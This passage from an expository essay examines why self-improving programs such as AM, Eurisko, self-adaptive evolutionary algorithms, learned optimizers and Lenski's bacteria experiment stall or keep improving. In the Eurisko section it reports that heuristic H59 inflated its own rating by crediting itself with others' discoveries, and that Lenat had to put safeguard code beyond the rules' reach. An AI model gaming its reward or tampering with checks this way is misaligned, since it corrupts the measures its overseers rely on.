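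Finney did not specify how ability and complexity affect the next round, so we need an assumption to see what the ratio implies. Suppose both start at 100, and each round raises ability by 10 per cent multiplied by the current ratio of ability to complexity. A program then improves faster the more able it is and the simpler its code. The table shows two such programs, one with a constant gain of 0.5 and one with a constant gain of 2.

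| Round | Ability (gain 0.5) | Complexity (gain 0.5) | Ability (gain 2) | Complexity (gain 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 105 |
| 2 | 120 | 142 | 122 | 111 |
| 3 | 130 | 166 | 135 | 117 |
| 4 | 140 | 192 | 150 | 123 |
| 5 | 151 | 220 | 169 | 131 |

With a gain of 2, the improvement per round rises from 10 percent in the first round to about 12 percent in the fifth, and it keeps rising. With a gain of 0.5, it falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent, but the program's ability still goes up by slightly more than ten points every round for as long as the process runs. Under these assumptions, a low gain prevents an explosion but doesn't cause a stall.

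Perry's program stopped abruptly, which a local optimum or a short list of possible edits explains better than a constant low gain does. The ratio could still explain a stop if the gain fell towards zero, or if improvements became too small for the test to detect. The ratio also depends on how one measures both quantities. Complexity can differ depending on whether one counts lines of code or rules, and a gain of 0.5 on one measure may be above 1 on another.

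### Why AM ran out

Lenat's first discovery program, AM (for "Automated Mathematician"), appeared in 1976. It looked for interesting mathematical concepts by editing short pieces of Lisp code. One piece, for example, tested whether something was a set whose elements were all sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" and got a test for lists of lists, which it then investigated as a new concept. It used 243 heuristics to choose its edits and got from elementary set theory to arithmetic, but it could not add new heuristics.

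Lenat (1983) concluded in *EURISKO* that AM had worked largely because of a fluke. Lisp grew out of mathematical ideas, so many useful mathematical concepts are very short when written in it. A simple edit to a short definition therefore often produced another useful concept. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edits rarely produced anything useful.

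Length matters so much because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with it. A language with 20 symbols has 8,000 expressions of three symbols, which a program can search completely, but more than ten trillion expressions of ten symbols. If the number of useful expressions grows more slowly, a search that was finding something every few minutes can appear to stop, even though its method hasn't changed.

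At first Lenat thought that AM had failed because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, repeats this diagnosis. The remedy seemed to be simply to let the program study heuristics the way it studied numbers. Eurisko was the attempt to do this, and for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, either of which could contain more than a page of Lisp, and editing that code almost always ruined it.

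Lenat solved this by breaking the rules up. In the later Eurisko, each heuristic is a *unit*, a record with dozens of named *slots*. Separate slots hold a quick check of whether the rule might apply, a slower check of whether it does, its actions, a history of its use and a rating of its worth. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three. The old editing operations then began producing useful heuristics again.

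This is better evidence about the cause of a stall than anything in Perry's case, because Lenat changed the suspected cause and the gains returned. But the change took six years and he altered other things too, so the gains may have had other causes. The case still suggests that the form of a program's rules can matter more than whether the program can read them, since the earlier Eurisko could already apply its heuristics to one another and made no progress.

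### How Eurisko revised a rule

Lenat describes in detail one revision that began with H12, a heuristic Eurisko had used many times. Another of Eurisko's heuristics was to try to generalise any operator with a long record of success, so Eurisko added generalising H12 to its agenda.

When Eurisko reached the task, another heuristic found that the quick relevance check in H12 joined its conditions with AND. Replacing AND with OR makes a check easier to pass, so Eurisko created a variant, H12′, with that one change. H12′ passed its quick check much more often than H12 did, but the slower check showed that it was relevant no more often, and the quick check took about as long as before. The change brought no benefit, so Eurisko deleted H12′.

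Eurisko then produced several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another prohibited generalising the quick relevance check, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most such rules would be too sweeping, so it followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the one about relevance checks.

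By the definitions used here, this is directed modification. Eurisko computed the new rules from its own code and a record of what had gone wrong, and those rules guided how it would edit heuristics in future. It did not simulate its own operation in the sense Zhang and colleagues require. If Lenat's description is accurate, the episode contradicts the claim that every change a system makes without introspection is blind.

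But access to its own code didn't ensure that Eurisko could improve it. Lenat had written the program's control procedure, which chooses what to work on, in a form that Eurisko could edit. He reports that its edits there always caused bugs, which he attributed to its inadequate grasp of programming and of learning. Eurisko also found that a fast Lisp comparison, EQ, could sometimes replace a slower one, EQUAL, and made the substitution in its own code. A few of these substitutions were improvements, but most were bugs. EQ is the stricter test, so the swap is safe only where the program never needs the looser one, and the line containing the comparison isn't enough to determine that.

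Eurisko's access to its own code also created a problem that Friedberg's machine could not have had. A heuristic called H59 soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture. Eurisko's rules had access to all its code, including any safeguards placed there, so Lenat finally put a small part of the code beyond their reach. He also describes a heuristic that recommended deleting every heuristic Eurisko had created and was itself one of the first to be deleted.

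### The fleet contests

Eurisko's best-known results came from tournaments for the science-fiction game Traveller. Players had a trillion credits to spend on designing a fleet of warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships, which made far too many combinations to search systematically. Lenat won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 with fleets designed with Eurisko, although nobody involved had played the game before the first tournament.

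Lenat started the program with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the design, simulated battles between the old fleet and the new one, and looked for general rules that explained which one won. The alterations were random at first, but Eurisko turned the patterns it found into heuristics that restricted later alterations. One heuristic was that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, just under the legal maximum of 100, and most of them were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

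In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost five of its 20 or so large ones. That left Eurisko with 81 ships against 15, and a few exchanges later it had 46 against one. Some of its more unusual ideas arose by accident. In one simulation, the only survivor on one side was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, and Eurisko made a rule of including a ship like it.

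While preparing for the contest, Eurisko eventually ran short of things to try, and its list of Traveller tasks shrank until the program merged it into a general list for games. After the organisers changed the rules for 1982, Eurisko found another winning fleet with help from the "nearly extreme" heuristic, so its methods had not reached their limit. The apparent stall may have occurred because there was little left to find in the first version of the game.

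Eurisko was less productive in mathematics. In about 500 hours, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had represented the subject too rigidly.

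Lenat also reports a Eurisko simulation in which animals competed and the fittest reproduced with mutations. The animals hardly improved when mutations were random, but they improved rapidly when heuristics guided the mutations, for instance by making thicker fur more likely to appear together with a thicker layer of fat. This is close to the experiment proposed earlier for testing the claim about blind change, and the result supports the view that information helps. However, Lenat gives no figures in the paper, and the heuristics were about the simulated animals and their mutations rather than the workings of Eurisko.

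### Competing explanations for the stalls

Such programs led many people in AI to doubt that a machine could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that sceptics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Attempts to build such a machine had repeatedly stalled at a disappointingly low level, and Hall considered AM and Eurisko the closest to success. He accepted that the experimental evidence so far supported the sceptics.

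The most general argument he discusses concerns *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some conclusions over others. Strong assumptions make a learner fast, but they limit what it can learn and make it more likely to get caught at a local optimum. Weak assumptions make it more general but too slow for difficult problems, so any practical learner would have limited scope. AM fits this description well, because its short Lisp definitions made it quick at elementary mathematics and poor at almost everything else.

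Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible. A bad assumption may trap one scientist, but a community of scientists can try many assumptions and eventually find one that works. He also argued that evolution would have stopped at single-celled life if it had AM's weakness. He thought the failed programs were below a threshold of general learning ability.

Hall also proposes a threshold, but it has nothing to do with simulating oneself, and his second example, evolution, doesn't introspect at all. The results from the three programs don't favor either his theory or that of Zhang and colleagues, because all three programs fall below both thresholds. Both theories are also hard to test with failures alone, since a defender can always say that any program that stopped was below the threshold.

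Four more specific explanations make different predictions:

- If a program is at a *local optimum*, larger changes or a different starting point should get it moving again. This fits Perry's program. Eurisko had a partial defence: when fleets beat one another in a circle, it treated the result as a local optimum and tried a very different design.
- If the *representation* is poor, rewriting the same rules in a better form should restore the gains without adding knowledge. Lenat came to favour this explanation, and the change from long rules to short slots supports it.
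- If the program has *too little knowledge*, new facts about the subject should help more than a new format. Eurisko's failed edits to its control code point this way. Lenat later moved on to Cyc, a project to encode a very large body of knowledge by hand, partly out of frustration with the work of supplying Eurisko with knowledge of each new field.
- If *complexity grows faster than ability*, gains should shrink gradually as the program gets larger, and simplifying it should help. AM's lengthening definitions are an example, though they equally support the explanation from representation.

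More than one of these may apply to the same program. None of them includes a program's inability to simulate itself. Self-simulation might help with some of them, for example by exposing a bug in an edit to the control code before the edit took effect. But it would not alone supply a better representation or make larger changes possible.

### How far to trust the Eurisko evidence

Eurisko is the most informative of the three cases and also the one with the most human involvement. Lenat wrote the 146 units that described the Traveller game and reviewed the program's work most mornings, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the 1981 victory about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. Because of his changes, the program's gains in the fleet contests don't count as sustained improvement. Without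 him it might have stalled much sooner. He believed it would have corrected some of the errors he removed, but only after wasting a lot of time.

Almost everything known about Eurisko's behaviour also comes from Lenat. The tournament wins were public, but the story of H12 and the comparison with random mutation rest on his reports. He kept the source code private during his lifetime. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. A University of Edinburgh research paper noted that very little later work had built on AM and that its behaviour was hard to replicate. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed AM, though Cyrano, his own reimplementation of Eurisko, did get from set theory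 to numbers.

Eurisko could read its own rules, keep records of their performance and use both to change how it made further changes, but it still found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. A program's access to its own rules therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a stall. This result fits the theory of Zhang and colleagues, which predicts that Eurisko would level off because it did not simulate itself. The H12 episode is harder to reconcile with their theory.

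A fairer test may now be possible, because Eurisko's source code turned up in public archives in 2023 and the program was running again by 2024. Researchers could run it without the morning reviews and swap its performance records for another system's, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

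## Evolutionary search that sets its own mutation rate

Evolutionary algorithms offer cleaner evidence than Eurisko because they run without supervision and mathematicians can prove whether the simplest ones get stuck. Most search blindly for good solutions by changing candidates at random and keeping the ones that score well. Some also adjust the size or frequency of these changes as they run, so they modify their own improver.

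### Random search with a guarantee

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one offspring at a time. On strings of $n$ bits, it works like this:

1. Start with a random string.
2. Copy the string, flipping each bit with probability $1/n$.
3. Keep the copy if it scores no worse than the original. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Go back to step 2.

Günter Rudolph, a computer scientist at the University of Dortmund, surveyed the conditions under which such algorithms reach the *global optimum*, the best solution there is, in *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*. One condition is enough here: a single mutation must be able to turn any string into any other, with a probability of at least some fixed $\delta > 0$. Each round then has at least that chance of producing the optimum, wherever the search happens to be. The probability that the optimum still hasn't appeared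 after $k$ rounds is at most

$$(1-\delta)^k$$

which falls to zero as $k$ grows. The algorithm therefore finds the optimum with probability one, and it never gives the optimum up because it rejects anything worse.

Mutations that make only small changes can also succeed, provided that a chain of them connects every solution to every other and that selection sometimes lets a worse solution survive, so the search can pass through bad solutions to reach good ones. The six-setting process described earlier moves one place at a time and never accepts a worse setting, so neither guarantee applies to it.

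Whether the search keeps its best solution also matters. In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph proved that a standard genetic algorithm, which doesn't protect its best solution, finds the optimum and loses it again infinitely often. Storing a copy of the best solution so far prevents this loss.

These theorems rule out the broadest version of the claim that blind change stalls. But they don't guarantee a quick result, because $\delta$ can be tiny. In the worst case, the (1+1) algorithm has to flip every bit at once, and the probability of that for 20 bits is about one in $10^{26}$.

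### How long it takes to cross a valley

Researchers often measure the waiting time with *jump functions*, which put a valley of low scores just before the best solution. For example, suppose the strings have 20 bits and crossing the valley takes three flips. A string with up to 17 ones scores three plus the number of ones. A string with 18 ones scores only 2, one with 19 ones scores 1, and the string of 20 ones scores 23. The search climbs easily to 17 ones, where it scores 20. To do better, it must flip all three remaining zeros at once and leave the other 17 bits unchanged.

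A search that flips one bit at a time gets stuck at 17 ones. Every possible change leads either to 16 ones, which scores 19, or to 18 ones, which scores 2. Both score lower than 17 ones, so the search rejects them however long it runs.

If the search instead flips each bit with probability 1/20, the probability of crossing in one trial is

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{3}\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{17} \approx \frac{1}{19{,}100}$$

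The average wait is $1/p$, or about 19,100 trials. The same calculation gives about 131 million trials for a valley that needs six flips. The calculation follows a general formula in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021).

On a graph, the scores of all these searches rise quickly and then stay flat, but only the one-bit search has stopped for good. Whether the others have stalled in practice depends on how long each trial takes. A computer that tests a million strings per second would cross the six-flip valley in a little over two minutes on average. A laboratory that needed an hour per test would take about 15,000 years to cross it, and more than two years to cross the three-flip valley.

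There are about 1.05 million strings of 20 bits, so a search that picked each string at random would find the best one after about that many trials on average. That is 125 times faster than the standard algorithm on the six-flip valley. Like Friedberg's machine, the algorithm is slower than random search because it keeps testing near copies of its current string. The table shows how the average wait, starting from the edge of the valley, changes with the mutation rate.

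| Chance of flipping each bit | Trials to make three flips | Trials to make six flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19,100 | 131 million |
| 3 in 20 | 4,700 | 854,000 |
| 6 in 20 | 15,900 | 202,000 |
| 10 in 20 (pure chance) | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |

In *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) proved that the best mutation rate for crossing a valley that takes $m$ simultaneous bit flips, in a string of $n$ bits, is about $m/n$, and that any fixed rate does badly on most valleys. They suggested drawing a new rate for every mutation from a distribution that usually gives low rates but sometimes gives very high ones. On valleys of eight flips, with strings of 20 to 150 bits, this search was at least 2,000 times faster than one with the standard rate. It had no more information to guide its mutations, but crossed sooner because it made a wider range of jumps.

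### Step sizes that shrink too fast

A search might also find a suitable mutation rate as it runs. *Evolution strategies*, which usually search over real numbers, have done this since the 1970s. They add a random amount to each number, and a *step size* sets the typical size of that amount. Under Ingo Rechenberg's one-fifth rule (1973), the search enlarges its steps if more than a fifth of recent mutations were improvements and shrinks them if fewer were. Hans-Paul Schwefel (1977) made the step size part of each candidate. Offspring inherit it with random changes, and competition determines which step sizes survive. Rudolph calls both methods *self-adaptation*.

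The one-fifth rule adjusts the step size using only the count of successful mutations. Successes become rare near the optimum, where smaller steps help, but also at a local optimum far from any better solution, where the search needs larger steps. The count is low in both cases, so the rule shrinks the steps in both.

Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that this mistake can be permanent, extending a one-dimensional proof from his earlier paper *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*. He considered a search at a local optimum, with a barrier between it and a region of better solutions. The search can escape only by clearing the barrier in one jump. Every failure multiplies the step size by a constant below one, so the probability $p_k$ of escaping on trial $k$ keeps falling. The probability of never escaping is

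$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p_k)$$

If every $p_k$ is below one, this product is greater than zero exactly when the $p_k$ have a finite sum. With steps of constant size, the sum is infinite and the search is sure to escape eventually. Rudolph showed that the sum is finite when the steps shrink by a constant factor. This holds even for Cauchy mutations, which produce very long jumps much more often than the usual bell curve does.

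Suppose the first trial has a one in ten chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next trial. The search then has about an 81 per cent chance of never escaping, and nearly all of its chance of escaping comes from the first few trials. If the chances instead fell more slowly, as 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and so on, escape would eventually be certain, but the search would still have a 24 per cent chance of being stuck after a million trials.

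This result is close to what the first version of Zhang and colleagues' preprint describes. A blind search that was sure to escape suboptimal solutions may get stuck at one permanently once it starts to modify its own step size. Preventing this doesn't require introspection, since a minimum step size would restore the guarantee. Rudolph also suggested adding an occasional mutation from a fixed distribution, which lets the search refine solutions quickly and still make long jumps, with little overhead. A defender of the introspection theory could point out that Rudolph supplied the insight the search lacked, but he did so only once, in the design, and the repaired search can escape without any insight of its own.

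Rudolph's proof covers searches that always keep their best solution and use a rule similar to the one-fifth rule. He saw no obvious reason why other versions would behave differently, but left the question open. Glasmachers (2017) later characterised when the (1+1) evolution strategy is certain to approach a critical point and when it may stop too early. Critical points generalise the places where a smooth landscape is level.

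### Mutation rates that evolve too low

A population might do better than a single parent, because lineages with different mutation rates can compete. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested this in Avida, a software world of self-copying programs. Each run started with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions, and copying errors replaced instructions at random. A program's speed doubled for each of 77 logic operations it could perform, and faster programs reproduced more.

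The researchers fixed the mutation rate at 15 different values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, and ran each setting 50 times for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6. They then let each program inherit its parent's rate, with a small random change half the time. The table gives fitness relative to the original program, as an average power of ten and as the equivalent number of doublings.

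| Mutation rate | Final fitness (power of ten) | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

In populations that started with a mutation rate of 10, the rate fell past the best value. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed more than 100 times below the best value. Clune and colleagues tried different ancestors, changing environments, a bias towards higher rates, and making the frequency of changes to the mutation rate depend on the rate itself, but the evolved rates were too low every time.

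This happens because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the harm shows immediately, while a useful mutation may take a long time to appear. When Clune and colleagues put programs that mutated at the best long-term rate in competition with identical programs that never mutated, the mutating programs died out within 40 generations in all 50 runs, leaving only programs that could no longer improve.

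Clune and colleagues suspected that fitness valleys made the problem worse, so they built a simpler world where they could set the valley's width. With no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the best value, and these populations did slightly better than those with the best fixed rate. With wide valleys, the best rate was higher but the evolved rate was lower. This decline reinforces itself because a lower mutation rate makes crossing a valley less likely, which gives lineages with even lower rates more time to take over.

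The researchers tested whether waiting was the cause by competing lineages with the best mutation rate in this world, 0.24, against lineages with a rate of 0.06. When everyone started on the near side of a valley, the 0.24 lineage took over in 149 of 250 runs and lost in 24, with no winner in the rest. When one member of the 0.24 lineage started on the far side, that lineage won 242 runs and lost none.

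The populations with fixed rates mutated just as blindly, so blindness can't explain these results. The difference arose because survival depended on a mutation rate's effects over a few generations, whereas the researchers judged the rate by fitness after 15,000.

The method used to find the best mutation rate lends some support to the idea that self-simulation could help. It involved running the whole system forward at each rate and comparing the outcomes, which a self-simulating system might do for itself. But the simulation would have to be long enough, because the lowest rate looked best for the first 50 generations and the rate of 4.6 took the lead only after about 230. An introspective system that looked 40 generations ahead would choose too low a rate, as natural selection did.

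*Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (2022) reports the same problem in evolutionary algorithms, where self-adaptive mutation rates often shrink to zero on rugged landscapes, again because most mutations are harmful. It proposes judging a rate by the best result in a group of offspring. Suppose a high rate produces nine offspring that lose ten points and one that gains five, while a rate of zero changes nothing. The high rate's average change is −8.5 points, so it loses to the zero rate when judged by the average but wins by five points when judged by the best offspring.

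*Population-based training*, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), can suffer from a similar bias. The method trains several neural networks side by side with different settings. At intervals, networks that are doing badly copy the weights and settings of better ones, then randomly alter the settings. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), this greedy process can lead to poor performance later in training. Good hand-designed schedules often keep the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, high for much of the training. But lowering it early may improve a network's current score enough that other networks copy the lower rate.

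### When selection can improve the improver

Selection can favour a better improver if lineages survive long enough for the improvement to pay off. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, proved this for a very simple world in which each individual is a list of numbers, $x^0, x^1, \ldots, x^n$ (the superscripts are labels, not powers). Fitness is just $x^0$. In every generation, each number increases by the next one in the list, plus some random noise:

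$$x^{i}_{t+1} = x^{i}_{t} + x^{i+1}_{t} + \text{noise}$$

$x^1$ is the speed at which fitness rises, $x^2$ is the rate at which that speed rises, and so on. Only noise changes the last number in the list.

Selection has no effect on $x^2$ or anything after it if only the fittest individual reproduces, but if at least two individuals survive each round, it favours higher values all the way up the list. For example, without noise, an individual A with the numbers 10, 1 and 0 is fitter now than B, which has 9, 1 and 1, so a rule that keeps one individual discards B. If both survive, A's fitness goes from 10 to 11, 12 and 13, while B's goes from 9 to 10, 12 and 15. B is ahead after three rounds because it improves at an increasing rate.

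In simulations with 2,048 individuals and two survivors per round, fitness grew roughly as $t^n$, where $t$ is the number of generations. When Lu and colleagues let the last number add to itself as well, fitness grew exponentially. With one survivor, the extra numbers made little difference.

This is a counterexample to the claim that blind self-modification must stall, since the changes are random and the population gets better at improving. But the setup is artificial, because fitness has no upper limit, there are no valleys, and a rise in any number helps the one before it. Clune and colleagues also found that evolution could set its own mutation rate well on this sort of smooth landscape. Even on simple forecasting tasks, adding more numbers didn't always help. When the task was to predict $t^2$, the average error fell from 13 million with no extra numbers to 0.56 with three. But for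 a sine wave, the error was about 13 times larger with three extra numbers than with two.

### Optimizers that trained one another

Two years before Lu and colleagues, researchers at Google reported a feedback loop in a much more complex system. An *optimizer* is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Adam, a popular optimizer, is a formula designed by people. A *learned optimizer* is itself a neural network, so it needs training too. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) described using an already trained learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, started without any trained optimizer.

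Ten learned optimizers with random initial weights trained one another on a wide range of machine-learning tasks. About every three hours, the system compared two of the ten on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer that had been training it, though half the time it then picked a different trainer at random.

At first the optimizers learned slowly or failed completely. After several days they matched Adam set to a single learning rate for all tasks, and this made them better at training one another. By the end of the ten-day run, on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task.

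Most of these changes were directed. The system ran an optimizer on a task for 200 to 800 steps, calculated how the optimizer's weights had affected the result, and passed this to another optimizer, which made the change. This resembles the simulate, evaluate and modify procedure of Zhang and colleagues, which also limits the number of steps. However, outside software organised the process, and no optimizer held a description of itself.

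Metz and colleagues reported results only on the kinds of tasks used for training, and ten days was too short to tell how long the gains would have lasted. They argued that the tasks were varied enough that an optimizer that did well on them would also be good at training itself. *VeLO* (2022), a later attempt on a larger scale, casts doubt on this. Its learned optimizers sometimes beat the usual methods at training other learned optimizers, but they tended to produce unstable ones. The paper concludes that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimizer was too unlike the tasks the optimizers had learned from. Perry's program may have failed for the same reason.

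In more recent work, language models propose the changes. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used two coding agents to rewrite a learned optimizer over 100 rounds. The agents could read its source code, earlier edits, logs and scores. One edited the optimizer, and the other edited the instructions for both agents, including its own. The program also kept earlier versions to branch from, as other coding agents do. The optimizer's score started at about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reached 0.920 in round 4. The version from round 63 scored 0.971, although it was based on one that scored only 0.918, slightly less than the round 4 version.

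In the final test, the best version scored 0.967, compared with 0.894 for the strongest existing method. Yu and colleagues call this a 121.7 per cent improvement, but that figure compares each method's lead over the weakest one. The gain is still large for a scale that stops at 1. It is less clear how much of it came from the agents' access to code and logs. The successful edit in round 4 produced something similar to SHADE, a published algorithm that may have been in the language model's training data. Swapping in another system's logs, as proposed earlier, would help settle this.

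### Populations, diversity and restarts

Several remedies free a search from a trap without giving it information about its own workings, but each works only in some situations. A larger population is often not enough. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) explains that standard algorithms with many parents and offspring need at least $n^m$ trials to cross a valley of $m$ flips, because a single mutation still has to make all $m$ flips. Mutation rates fell too low in Clune and colleagues' experiments even with 3,600 programs in each population.

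Diversity helps if the algorithm can combine parents. Suppose two strings on the edge of the three-flip valley each have 17 ones, but their zeros are in different places. If an offspring takes each bit from either parent at random, it has a one in 64 chance of getting the right bit in all six places where the parents differ. Mutation alone has a one in 19,100 chance of crossing the valley. For the six-flip valley, combining two parents on its edge with zeros in different places succeeds one time in 4,096, compared with one in 131 million for mutation.

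This works only while the parents differ. Successful candidates tend to fill a population with their copies, and combining two identical copies produces nothing new. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes sustaining diversity as one of the main challenges for self-adaptive methods. An algorithm that relies on combining parents may therefore need a rule that keeps them different.

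A better rule for adjusting the mutation rate can help as well. The one-fifth rule shrinks the steps after repeated failure, but a search could enlarge them instead. According to *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019), a self-adjusting mutation rate can match the best fixed rate for a jump function to within a constant factor. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) proves that self-adaptation can be exponentially faster than a fixed rate in some populations that don't always keep their best member. These searches benefit from modifying themselves, although they use no more information than the one that Rudolph proved could get stuck.

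Restarts help if different starting points lead to different places. In the example with shrinking steps, one run has an 81 per cent chance of never escaping, but the chance that every run fails falls to about 13 per cent with ten independent runs and less than 2 per cent with 20. Rudolph thought repeated runs of a fast self-adaptive search might be good enough in practice, since a search guaranteed to succeed can take impossibly long. On a jump function, nearly every random start leads to the edge of the same valley, so restarting gains almost nothing. In *On Self-Adaptive Mutation Restarts for Evolutionary Robotics with Real Rotorcraft* (2017), flight controllers evolved faster with self-adaptive mutation than with fixed rates, but adding restarts made the results vary more.

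A changing environment can sometimes keep mutation rates up. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which selection favoured larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further. Mutation rates can also rise in bacteria that face new conditions. But when Clune and colleagues varied the environment in Avida at several speeds, the evolved rates were still too low.

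## Bacteria that keep adapting by blind mutation

The longest controlled test of blind change under selection began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. By 2019, this long-term evolution experiment had passed 68,000 generations, according to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*.

Every day, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh broth, where a small amount of glucose limits growth. The cells multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so an ancestor can later compete directly against its descendants.

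Copying errors change the bacteria's DNA without using any information about what limits the cells' growth, and growth in the flask determines which changes survive. The researchers keep conditions as constant as they can and do not edit the bacteria, so any continuing gains meet the working definition of sustained improvement.

### Measuring fitness

To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved sample with a reference strain and let them compete under the experiment's usual conditions. A harmless genetic marker makes one's colonies red and the other's white, so counting them before and after shows how much each has grown. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates. If the ancestor doubles five times while the evolved sample doubles eight times, the sample has a fitness of 8/5, or 1.6, compared with 1 for the ancestor.

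Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of such measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted values. With $w$ for average fitness and $t$ for generations, the first curve is a hyperbola:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431}$$

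The fraction $t/(t+4431)$ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so fitness can't rise above 1.7007. The second curve is a power law, which has no ceiling:

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |

Gains slow greatly on both curves. Under the power law, fitness rises by 0.46 in the first 10,000 generations but by only 0.03 between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Later, each tenfold increase in time raises fitness by about 24 per cent. After a million generations, or a little over 400 years of daily transfers, the power law gives a fitness of 2.25, while the hyperbola gives 1.698.

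Wiser and colleagues preferred the power law because it fitted better and made better forecasts. When they used only the first 20,000 generations to predict the rest, the power law was accurate and the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

### Do the gains continue?

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They could test only nine populations, because the standard method no longer worked for the other three. Average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent over the 20,000 generations, compared with forecasts of 3.9 per cent from the power law and 1.3 per cent from the hyperbola. All nine populations improved in both halves of the period.

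Under the hyperbolic model, fitness could rise by only another 4.3 per cent after generation 40,000, however long the experiment ran. The measured gain already exceeded that limit, though by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Fitness also rose slightly more than the power law predicted, so these data give no reason to prefer a curve that flattens sooner.

The case for the power law partly depends on how researchers measure fitness. Suppose the evolved cells still double three more times than the ancestor, but use more food per cell, so the food runs out earlier. The evolved cells might then double seven times instead of eight, and the ancestor four times instead of five. The ratio rises from 1.6 to 1.75, although the evolved cells' lead over a whole day of growth is unchanged. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, simulated a case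 like this, in which the daily lead levelled off while the ratio kept rising.

When they reanalysed the real data from the first 50,000 generations, the power law fitted better on both measures, but only narrowly. With the ratio, the power law accounted for 70.1 per cent of the variation among the individual measurements and the hyperbola for 68.2 per cent. The successful forecasts are therefore stronger evidence for the power law than its fit is.

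The curve is also weak evidence about why the gains slow, because different models produce similar curves. Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from a model whose two main features are explained in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* Lineages with different useful mutations compete, so some of those mutations are lost, and a useful mutation tends to help less in a fitter strain. But *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2016) derives a similar curve while assuming no competition between useful mutations. Wiser (2015) also found power-law gains in Avida, the world of self-copying programs described earlier.

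### Mutators, a near-stall and a new food

In three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested, the rate of single-letter mutations had risen about 100-fold. These three were the fittest at all three time points, and the probability of that happening by chance at any one time point is one in 84. Digital organisms in Avida settled on mutation rates that were too low, but these populations evolved higher rates and benefited.

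One population, Ara+1, came close to stalling. It was at least 4 per cent less fit than any other, and between generations 50,000 and 60,000 it gained only 0.2 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Because it was the least fit, one would have expected it to improve faster than similar populations. Lenski and colleagues concluded that it was stuck in a region with few opportunities for improvement.

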